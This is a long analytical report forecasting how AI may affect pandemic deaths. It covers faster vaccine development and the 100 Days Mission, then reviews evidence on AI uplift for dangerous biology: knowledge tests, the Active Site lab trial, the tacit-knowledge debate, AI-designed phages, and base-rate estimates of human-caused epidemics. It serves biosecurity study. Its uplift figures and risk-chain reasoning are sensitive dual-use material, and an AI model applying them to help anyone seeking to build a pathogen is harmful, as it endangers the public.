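The Bundibugyo epidemic is the best recent test of how quickly the world can develop a vaccine. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, CEPI's Lurie and Kelland (2026) write that the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the country reported its first case. This was less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. Lurie and Kelland credit earlier investment in vaccine technologies, laboratories and partnerships for this speed, and do not mention AI.

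The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus, from the University of Oxford, entered an efficacy trial in the DRC on 30 November (Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026)), 199 days after the country declared the outbreak. Moderna's phase 3 trial of its COVID-19 vaccine also began 199 days after the release of the virus's genome. The comparison isn't exact, because the two counts start from different events and Moderna had far more money and a safer place to work. Still, the Oxford vaccine did not reach its efficacy trial any sooner, despite almost seven more years of progress in AI.

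The Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough of the Oxford vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials. Making doses for a whole population is a bigger job, and factories also have to test every batch. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that CEPI wants to bring AI into regional vaccine factories. There is little evidence yet of how many days this would save in an epidemic.

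AI can help predict demand and plan deliveries, but it can't make rich countries share scarce doses. By the end of 2021, more than 90 countries had not reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of their people. A study of Indonesia, *Mathematical modelling of the 100 day target for vaccine availability*, found that the benefit of a vaccine depended mainly on how early it arrived, how many people accepted it and how steadily health services could deliver it.

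### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, CEPI proposed that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 governments back this goal, known as the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. CEPI's *100 day mission* compares the 100-day target with the 326 days that COVID-19 vaccines took. To meet it, developers would need tested vaccine technologies, trial sites ready to start, spare factory capacity and money available at once, as well as quick design. They would also need markers in the blood that show whether a vaccine is likely to work, so that regulators don't have to wait for volunteers to fall ill.

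The world can't yet meet the 100-day target for most threats. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell in 2024, and the United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut health or research funding in 2025. The US government closed a network of centres looking for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In August 2025 it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA.

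In September 2026, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's next five-year plan (CEPI, 2026). But a month earlier, Lurie and Kelland had said that CEPI needed another $128 million for its Bundibugyo vaccines alone, and that late-stage trials would face delays without it.

CEPI is also planning an AI system called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It would combine genetic, epidemiological and trial data, judge whether a new pathogen could cause a pandemic, and propose vaccine designs in minutes, hours or days (CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*). The World Economic Forum (2026), which supports the project, describes AI agents that would help with tasks from surveillance to regulatory applications. The system could save the most time on the work after design, but it has not yet been tested in an epidemic.

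Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late for many people. By 26 August, 103 days after the declaration of the Bundibugyo outbreak, 2,786 people had died, according to WHO. If everybody at risk had received a perfect vaccine that day, it could have prevented at most the 3,423 deaths since then, or 55% of the total so far. It would have prevented fewer, because some of those people were already infected.

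### What an earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have achieved

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many deaths the mission would have averted if it had succeeded in 2020. They fitted a model of COVID-19 transmission to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then moved the start of vaccination to 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality, and kept each country's actual pace of vaccination.

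In the model, the earlier start averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, with a range of 7.70 to 8.68 million. These were 57% of all excess deaths in that period, and were in addition to the deaths the real vaccines prevented.

| Countries by income | Deaths averted | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 million | 1.10 |
| Upper-middle | 1.94 million | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 million | 1.44 |
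| Low | 0.26 million | 0.41 |

Lower-middle-income countries gained the most in total because they have large populations and many, such as India, suffered a huge wave of deaths in 2021 when they had vaccinated few people. High-income countries gained less because the real vaccines had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent there. Low-income countries also gained less because their populations are younger and so less likely to die of COVID-19.

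These figures assume that governments would have kept their restrictions for as long as they really did, which is unlikely if most old people were already vaccinated. When Barnsley and colleagues let countries lift restrictions within two months of reaching their vaccination targets, the deaths averted fell to 5.76 million, or about 39% of the total, but countries would have had an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions. With unlimited vaccine supply, stronger health systems and no early lifting, the estimate rose to 11.01 million deaths averted.

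The model can't show how the virus would have evolved if people had been vaccinated sooner. A variant that escaped the vaccines might have appeared earlier, which would have reduced the benefit. The study also assumes that factories could have made enough doses by April 2020. CEPI, which started the mission, paid for the research, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

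### How much of the gain to credit to AI

Barnsley and colleagues did not examine how a vaccine could arrive 232 days sooner, so a forecaster has to judge how many of those days AI could save. Dividing the 8.33 million deaths averted by 232 days gives about 36,000 for each day saved. This average is rough, because a day saved just before a large wave averts many more deaths than one saved in a quiet month.

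The next table applies that average to Moderna's timeline. The assumptions, chosen for illustration, are that AI could make design instantaneous, shorten trials and authorisation by a fifth, and cut the time before the first trial by a third. The last column shows the result if countries had lifted restrictions early.

| What AI shortens | Days saved | Share of deaths averted | With restrictions lifted early |
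|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 3 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Design, trials and authorisation | 58 | 14% | 10% |
| All of these and early manufacture | 79 | 19% | 13% |
| The full 100 Days Mission | 232 | 57% | 39% |

If AI had sped up only design, it would have averted at most about 110,000 deaths out of more than 14 million. Shortening trials by a fifth would have averted almost 20 times as many. AI that drafts trial documents, finds volunteers and analyses results may therefore matter more in an epidemic than AI that designs better proteins.

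AI could save more time with an unfamiliar virus. If design would otherwise take three months, as it did for Lassa, and AI reduced it to a few days, saving almost 90 days would prevent about 22% of deaths by the same arithmetic. But this estimate applies only if the designers would otherwise have neither a related virus to learn from nor today's AI tools, and the baseline already includes those tools.

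Some of the days saved on trials would also come from other causes, such as standing trial networks or new rules from regulators. If AI gets half the credit for the third row of the table, its share falls to between 7% and 10% of deaths.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Scientists must identify a new pathogen before they can develop vaccines, antibodies and most tests for it. Other defences can be in place before an epidemic or start on its first day. Masks and respirators block many kinds of airborne particle, while ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or inactivate viruses in indoor air. How well these defences work depends on how the disease spreads. Cleaning the air would do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, but gloves and gowns help a great deal.

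The evidence for these defences is mixed. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9%. The effect might have been larger if more people had worn masks or the masks had been better. A study of Italian schools found about three-quarters fewer infections in classrooms with mechanical ventilation, but it was not randomised, so those schools may have differed in other ways.

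AI adds little to these defences directly, although an earlier warning would give people more time to use them. They still affect the forecast, because a faster vaccine can't save people whose deaths clean air has already prevented. They could be especially valuable if someone altered a virus to escape existing vaccines. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, puts more weight on preparing for known viruses, because he thinks AI can help people modify those but can't invent entirely new ones. If he is right, vaccines prepared in advance would still be useful against many human-caused epidemics. Protective equipment and clean air would help even if he is wrong.

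### A range for the forecast

Further progress in AI would plausibly reduce deaths in a large epidemic by 1% to 30%, with a median estimate of about 8%. In an epidemic that would otherwise kill 22.1 million people, as COVID-19 did, an 8% reduction would save about 1.8 million lives. If such an epidemic has a 2% chance of occurring each year, that is about 35,000 expected deaths averted a year, more than the 19,000 from the phase 3 vaccine in the earlier example.

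The low end of the range applies if AI speeds up only design and analysis, while trials, manufacturing and delivery take as long as before. It also applies to an epidemic in a war zone, or one that peaks before any vaccine is ready. The 2009 influenza pandemic peaked in the United States in October, when few people had been able to get the new vaccine.

The top of the range would require AI to save about 120 of the 232 days, or somewhat fewer if it also brought earlier warnings and better treatments. It would also require regulators to accept blood markers as evidence that a vaccine works, instead of waiting a long time for infections among trial participants, and governments to pay for trial sites and factories before an epidemic began. A forecaster should move towards 30% if, in the next serious outbreak, AI helps to get a vaccine from genome to efficacy trial in two or three months instead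 of six and a half.

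## Judging whether AI makes dangerous biology easier

To estimate the deaths AI could cause, a forecaster first needs evidence of uplift, meaning how much better people do at dangerous biology with AI than without it. The most direct test would be to ask people to make a dangerous pathogen with and without AI, but that would be unethical. Researchers use safer substitutes instead, some of which are much closer proxies for real harm than others.

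| Evidence, from least to most direct | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether a model answers hard questions correctly | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Written plans and computer-based tasks | Whether people plan or analyse better with AI | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete practical tasks more often with AI | Obtaining a laboratory and carrying out a whole project |
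| Incidents | What people have really tried to do | Attempts that nobody noticed |

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what a test measured and which claims the result supports. For example, outscoring virologists on an exam shows that a model has extensive knowledge of virology, but not whether it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

There have been too few incidents to estimate how much easier AI makes dangerous biology. No publicly known epidemic has begun with AI's help. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed show that some people seek AI's help with dangerous work, but not whether that help made them more likely to succeed.

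### Knowledge tests

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. A model has to pick out every correct statement from a list, so random guessing on a list of five would succeed only about 3% of the time. Virologists with access to the internet but not AI average about 22%.

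In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. The best models now score about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a newer version with fewer opportunities for shortcuts, and it again scored about 61%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions but did worse on two other biology tests. These scores come from a model with its biological filters switched off and exclude questions it refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

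A low score on such a test used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than an expert probably couldn't replace one. A senior author of the Active Site laboratory trial, discussed below, points out in an article for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score is harder to interpret, because a novice using the model may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

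Newer tests are designed to resemble everyday research more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the images that scientists choose for publication can hide how ambiguous most results are. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test, in which the model has to predict whether each of 21 experiments will support a hypothesis. The experiments are unpublished, so the model can't have read the answers during training.

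Choosing the next experiment is still difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to the point of a decision, then compared their choices with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. This suggests that a scientist who can supply the hint would get more out of the same model than a novice. However, the test has only 20 tasks, and it treats the laboratory's decision as correct even when another experiment might have worked as well.

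### Written plans and computer-based tasks

The first studies of people using LLMs, two of which Chan and colleagues cite, found little effect. OpenAI asked 100 people to answer questions about creating a biological threat, and those with GPT-4 did slightly but not significantly better than those with only the internet. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, plans written with an LLM were not significantly more viable than plans written without one. Both studies used models that are now very old.

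Anthropic found a much larger difference with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In its trial, people without the model scored 25% on average for their plans to acquire a biological weapon, and people with it scored 63%. Such trials had only about eight to ten participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy did written tasks, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer tasks under one condition or the other, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with LLMs could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

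Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests the experts took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so this doesn't show that a novice with an LLM knows more than an expert. On many tests the LLMs alone did better than novices using them, which means the participants weren't getting the best out of the LLMs.

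A ratio can also make low accuracy sound impressive. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, which doesn't quite match the study's estimate. If they are roughly right, though, novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. The study is good evidence that LLMs help novices solve difficult problems on a computer, but it can't show whether a novice could turn a correct answer into a successful experiment.

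### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

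The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

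Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three core tasks as the main result. Only nine people managed it.

| Result | LLM group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

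The LLM group did slightly worse on the main result, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters and also with LLMs more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead.

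The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to succeed, and outside forecasters had also expected far more successes than there were. At the actual success rate, the trial would probably have found no significant difference even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

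The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The LLM group had a higher success rate in four of the five. On the easiest core task, it finished about six days sooner, and its higher success rate was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session but not among all participants. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

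Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in the participants' skill. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. According to the model, there was about an 85% chance that LLMs helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result planned in advance. The 1.42 estimate is still the most useful number from the trial, because the main result is so imprecise.

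Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial could underestimate how much AI would help a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never showed a model a picture of their work. Participants had 39 sessions totaling 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study the tasks at home. But those who used LLMs most did no better at the easiest core task than those who used them least, so more use alone might not have helped.

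In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a participant who succeeded could have carried out such a project alone.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The METR article proposes two such trials a year, each covering several models. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Adding another model costs little once participants are in place, so the harder problem is finding people who can run a trial.

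### Wrong advice from the models

The trial's result may be due to the novices' lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily provide, or to bad advice from the models. Bad advice should become less of a problem as models improve, so a forecaster needs to know how much each factor contributed.

SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on one core task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people in the LLM group seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

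The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original data implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's result to mistakes by the models. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the important errors and coped better with badly written questions. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift.

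The possible improvement is large for this one task. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had had a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too optimistic, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Those 25 would still have had to complete the other tasks. A better answer to an old question also doesn't show that a person would succeed in a laboratory, so the reanalysis is a good reason to raise an estimate of uplift but can't replace a new trial.

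### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down or teach. Many experts think the lack of it is the main reason a beginner with good instructions would still fail to make a biological weapon. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes struggled because this knowledge was hard to pass on and the way they were organised made this harder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody.

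*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, and how to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think basic skills could be enough to cause harm, and that far too many people can learn them for inexperience to be a good defence. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in the genetic engineering competition iGEM.

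The Active Site trial supports each side on some points. Hong and colleagues had expected the easiest core task to be hard because it depends on technique and on judging results by eye, but 55% of novices with only the internet completed it. This weakens the claim that beginners can't learn such skills without a teacher. But very few participants completed all three core tasks, even with the equipment provided. Four working weeks may have been too short, since Jia and colleagues themselves say that some of the skills take months.

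The disagreement is mostly about how much expert judgement a dangerous project requires. If routine skills are enough, many people could already succeed without AI, so the existing risk is higher than sceptics think and AI has less to add in the laboratory. If the project needs expert judgement, the existing risk is lower, but an AI that could supply that judgement would add much more. The LabBench results suggest that AI can't yet supply it reliably. A forecaster who changes sides should revise both the estimate of risk without AI and the estimate of uplift.

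The history of failed programmes is weaker evidence than it may seem. The well-funded groups that failed had no AI and much less published biology to learn from. The history is also incomplete, because governments and criminals have good reasons to hide their successes.

### Trained scientists

There are far fewer trained scientists than novices, but they start much closer to success. They are also better able to spot wrong answers and ask good questions. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, access to the model raised the accuracy of biologists with PhDs by 0.88 points out of 10, compared with 0.25 points for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain for experts is consistent with the idea that using a model well takes knowledge.

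Later models gave experts more help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with relevant expertise scored nearly twice as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Their plans still contained errors serious enough to make the plans fail.

Anthropic now distinguishes between helping people make known weapons and helping them invent new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. It reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. These are a company's judgements about its own products, based on many tests, not measurements of how often people would succeed.

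Teams of experts tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If the teams took roughly 16 hours, the model made the work about seven times as fast.

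But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Saving 13 days on a plan that won't work doesn't bring anyone much closer to a weapon, though it could let a team reject bad ideas sooner. The 15 days is also the graders' estimate, and participants can't really know how they would have done without the model.

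Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold for new weapons. He objects that the company hasn't made clear what result would show that a model had crossed it, and he doubts that this method would reveal this in time.

All these expert studies covered only planning or analysis. No published trial appears to have measured how much LLMs help trained scientists with practical laboratory work of this kind. This may be the largest gap in the evidence, because a small improvement for someone already close to success could matter more than a large one for a beginner. The METR article calls for pilot studies to begin now, but expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the research is new.

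### AI-designed bacteriophages

For biological design tools, unlike LLMs, the question is whether AI can propose a working virus not found in nature. The 16 working bacteriophages described earlier are the clearest evidence that it can. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues released the work in 2025, and *Science* published it in 2026. They tested about 300 AI-generated genomes, so roughly 5% worked. Some of the new phages killed bacteria faster than the natural phage they were modelled on, and a mixture of the new phages overcame resistance to the natural one in three strains of *E. coli*.

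Scientists disagree about how new these phages are. The most distinctive was about 93% identical to its closest known natural relative. It could count as a new species, because a common rule places phages that are less than 95% identical in different species. Jef Boeke, a biologist at New York University, noted in *MIT Technology Review* that some had new genes or a different gene order. Craig Venter, who led the team that made the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, told the magazine that the method was "just a faster version of trial-and-error experiments".

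Both descriptions can be right. The AI had learned from many related phages, and the researchers gave it a natural phage as a model, so it did not invent a new kind of virus from nothing. But genome changes that are harmless individually can fail in combination, so finding dozens or hundreds that work together is more than random mutation. This fits Kaelber's view that AI can help people modify known viruses but not invent entirely new ones.

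The experiment shows that AI can design a complete viral genome under favourable conditions. It is much weaker evidence that AI could design a new virus that causes disease in people. These phages have very small genomes, scientists know many of their relatives, and a laboratory can quickly and safely test hundreds of designs on bacteria. To count as a success, a phage also only had to infect and kill bacteria in a dish. A virus that caused an epidemic would have to grow in the human body, escape immunity and spread from person to person. The National Academies committee found that scientists lack good data linking viral sequences to these traits.

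The same data would be valuable for designing vaccines, so researchers have good reasons to collect them. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that this obstacle will last for decades. General AI agents are also becoming able to rebuild specialised biological tools from published descriptions, so the most capable tools may not stay with the groups that made them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines this ability.

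### A working estimate of uplift

The trial's estimate of 1.42 times is the best starting point for novices using the LLMs of mid-2025. Models have improved since then, and the reanalysis suggests that better advice could have raised success on one task considerably. For the best models of late 2026, a median of about 2 times seems reasonable, with a range from 1 to 4. This assumes that people can use the models without filters, as they could in the trial. The forecast is a judgement based on one trial and its reanalysis, and the next laboratory trial should count for more than any number of new exam scores.

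For trained scientists, a median ratio of about 1.5, with a range from 1 to 3, would account for their better use of AI and for many of them already being able to do routine tasks without it. Nobody has tested this estimate in a laboratory, and it covers only work with established methods. There is too little evidence to estimate a ratio for inventing a new pathogen, but AI could still matter there even if the chance of success remained very small.

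These ratios apply to single tasks, and a whole project has many. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, a ratio of only 1.2, the overall chance rises to about 0.6%, roughly six times the original chance. The effect would be smaller if the same people tend to succeed at every step, or if AI helps with only some steps. If it helped with five of the ten, the overall chance would rise to about 0.24%, roughly two and a half times the original chance.

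## Estimating the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic

Better AI makes some steps towards a human-caused epidemic much easier and hardly affects others. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how likely such an epidemic already is before deciding how much AI adds to the risk.

### The historical record

Known terrorist attacks with biological weapons have killed very few people, and none has started an epidemic. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of 130 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain biological agents. Of these, 26 succeeded, but obtaining an agent is only an early step toward causing an epidemic.

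States have done more damage. The Japanese army's biological attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s caused disease outbreaks, and the highest estimates of the death toll are several hundred thousand, though the records are poor.

Laboratory accidents matter more for a modern base rate. Anthrax that leaked from a Soviet military site in 1979 killed at least 66 people but did not spread further. The influenza epidemic of 1977 killed an estimated 700,000 people. Its virus was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, so many scientists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial reintroduced it. The origin of COVID-19 is also unsettled. In 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared.

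The base rate depends heavily on whether the 1977 influenza epidemic and COVID-19 are counted as human-caused. Suppose a forecaster counts human-caused epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths from 1950 to 2025. A count of zero over those 76 years is consistent with any yearly chance up to about 4%. Counting the 1977 influenza gives one event, or 1.3% a year, and adding COVID-19 gives 2.6%. A forecaster who thought that the 1977 epidemic had a 50% chance of a human cause, and COVID-19 a 25% chance, would count 0.75 events, or about 1% a year.

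The record can't settle the disagreements among experts either. If the true probability were 0.3% a year, the chance of having no human-caused epidemic in those 76 years would have been about 80%. At 1.5% a year, it would have been 32%. So even if there were no human-caused epidemics in that period, the record favours the lower figure by a factor of only about two and a half.

The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Governments don't publish every plot they stop. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists he interviewed thought more than ten people a year intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a long quiet period can end quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. And biology has become cheaper and better documented, which could make attackers'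 past failures less relevant.

### Multiplying the chain

When history offers so few events, forecasters can estimate each step separately and multiply:

yearly probability ≈ capable people × share who try in a year × chance of success × chance of wide spread

Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, did this for deliberate attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. He counted only epidemics that killed at least 10,000 people. He then imagined AI that helped with both laboratory work and planning, enough that another 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. The table gives his estimates and their 90% intervals. His number of capable people already accounts for the chance of success.

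| | Without that AI | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Deaths a year, median of simulations | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to attempt an attack. He estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million people with PhDs in laboratory biology, and 0.03 per million science graduates. The sevenfold rise also depends on his assumption that AI would double the rate of attempts among less trained people by making an attack seem more feasible. Without that assumption,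 his central values imply a four- to fivefold rise.

The figures for intent are the weakest part of the model. Righetti compared estimates from past terrorism cases, rarer kinds of violence such as attempts to assassinate American presidents, and expert forecasts, and they differed by orders of magnitude. He also judged that most would-be attackers would give up. Of those who put in a month of work, he expected about a third to continue for three months and 8% for a year. If AI shortened the work, people who would otherwise have lost interest could therefore succeed.

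The deaths in the last row are medians. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives an average of 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the 2,000 in the table. The average is higher because a minority of Righetti's simulations have far more deaths.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the same scenario. This is only weak confirmation, because they had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and some of them gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. Righetti also worked on the Active Site trial and on the 2025 survey described below, and he used the survey's data in his model, so the three sources are not independent.

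His estimate covers only part of the risk. A total also has to include states, larger groups and accidents in legitimate laboratories.

### Why risk and uplift rise by different amounts

Suppose the yearly risk without further AI progress is 0.3% (an invented number), divided among four sources. AI helps untrained people most, but they account for little of that 0.3%.

| Source of the epidemic | Yearly risk before | Multiplied by | Yearly risk after |
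|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in legitimate laboratories | 0.12% | 1.1 | 0.132% |
| States and organised groups | 0.08% | 1.2 | 0.096% |
| Trained individuals | 0.08% | 1.5 | 0.120% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.02% | 4 | 0.080% |
| Total | 0.30% | 1.43 | 0.428% |

Quadrupling the risk from untrained people, with smaller increases for other groups, raises the total by only 43%. Novices could therefore become four times as capable with only a modest change in overall risk. Uplift for trained people deserves more attention than it gets because, in the same table, doubling the risk from them would add as much as quintupling the risk from untrained people.

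The total can also rise by more than the uplift on a single task, because small improvements at many steps multiply, as in the ten-step project described earlier. Increases in ability and intent also multiply. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises, from 1% to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the graduates' rate of attempts rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. The risk would grow much more slowly if AI made attacks easier without making anyone more interested in them.

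### The 2025 survey

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate these risks directly. The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

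Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen abilities that LLMs might gain, assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown the ability. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the troubleshooting exam described earlier. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

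Many of the participants knew the subject well, yet most expected AI to reach that score after 2030. It had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they expected. Working with SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 could match a top team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI had probably also passed another of the thirteen tests, on long written questions about biological threats.

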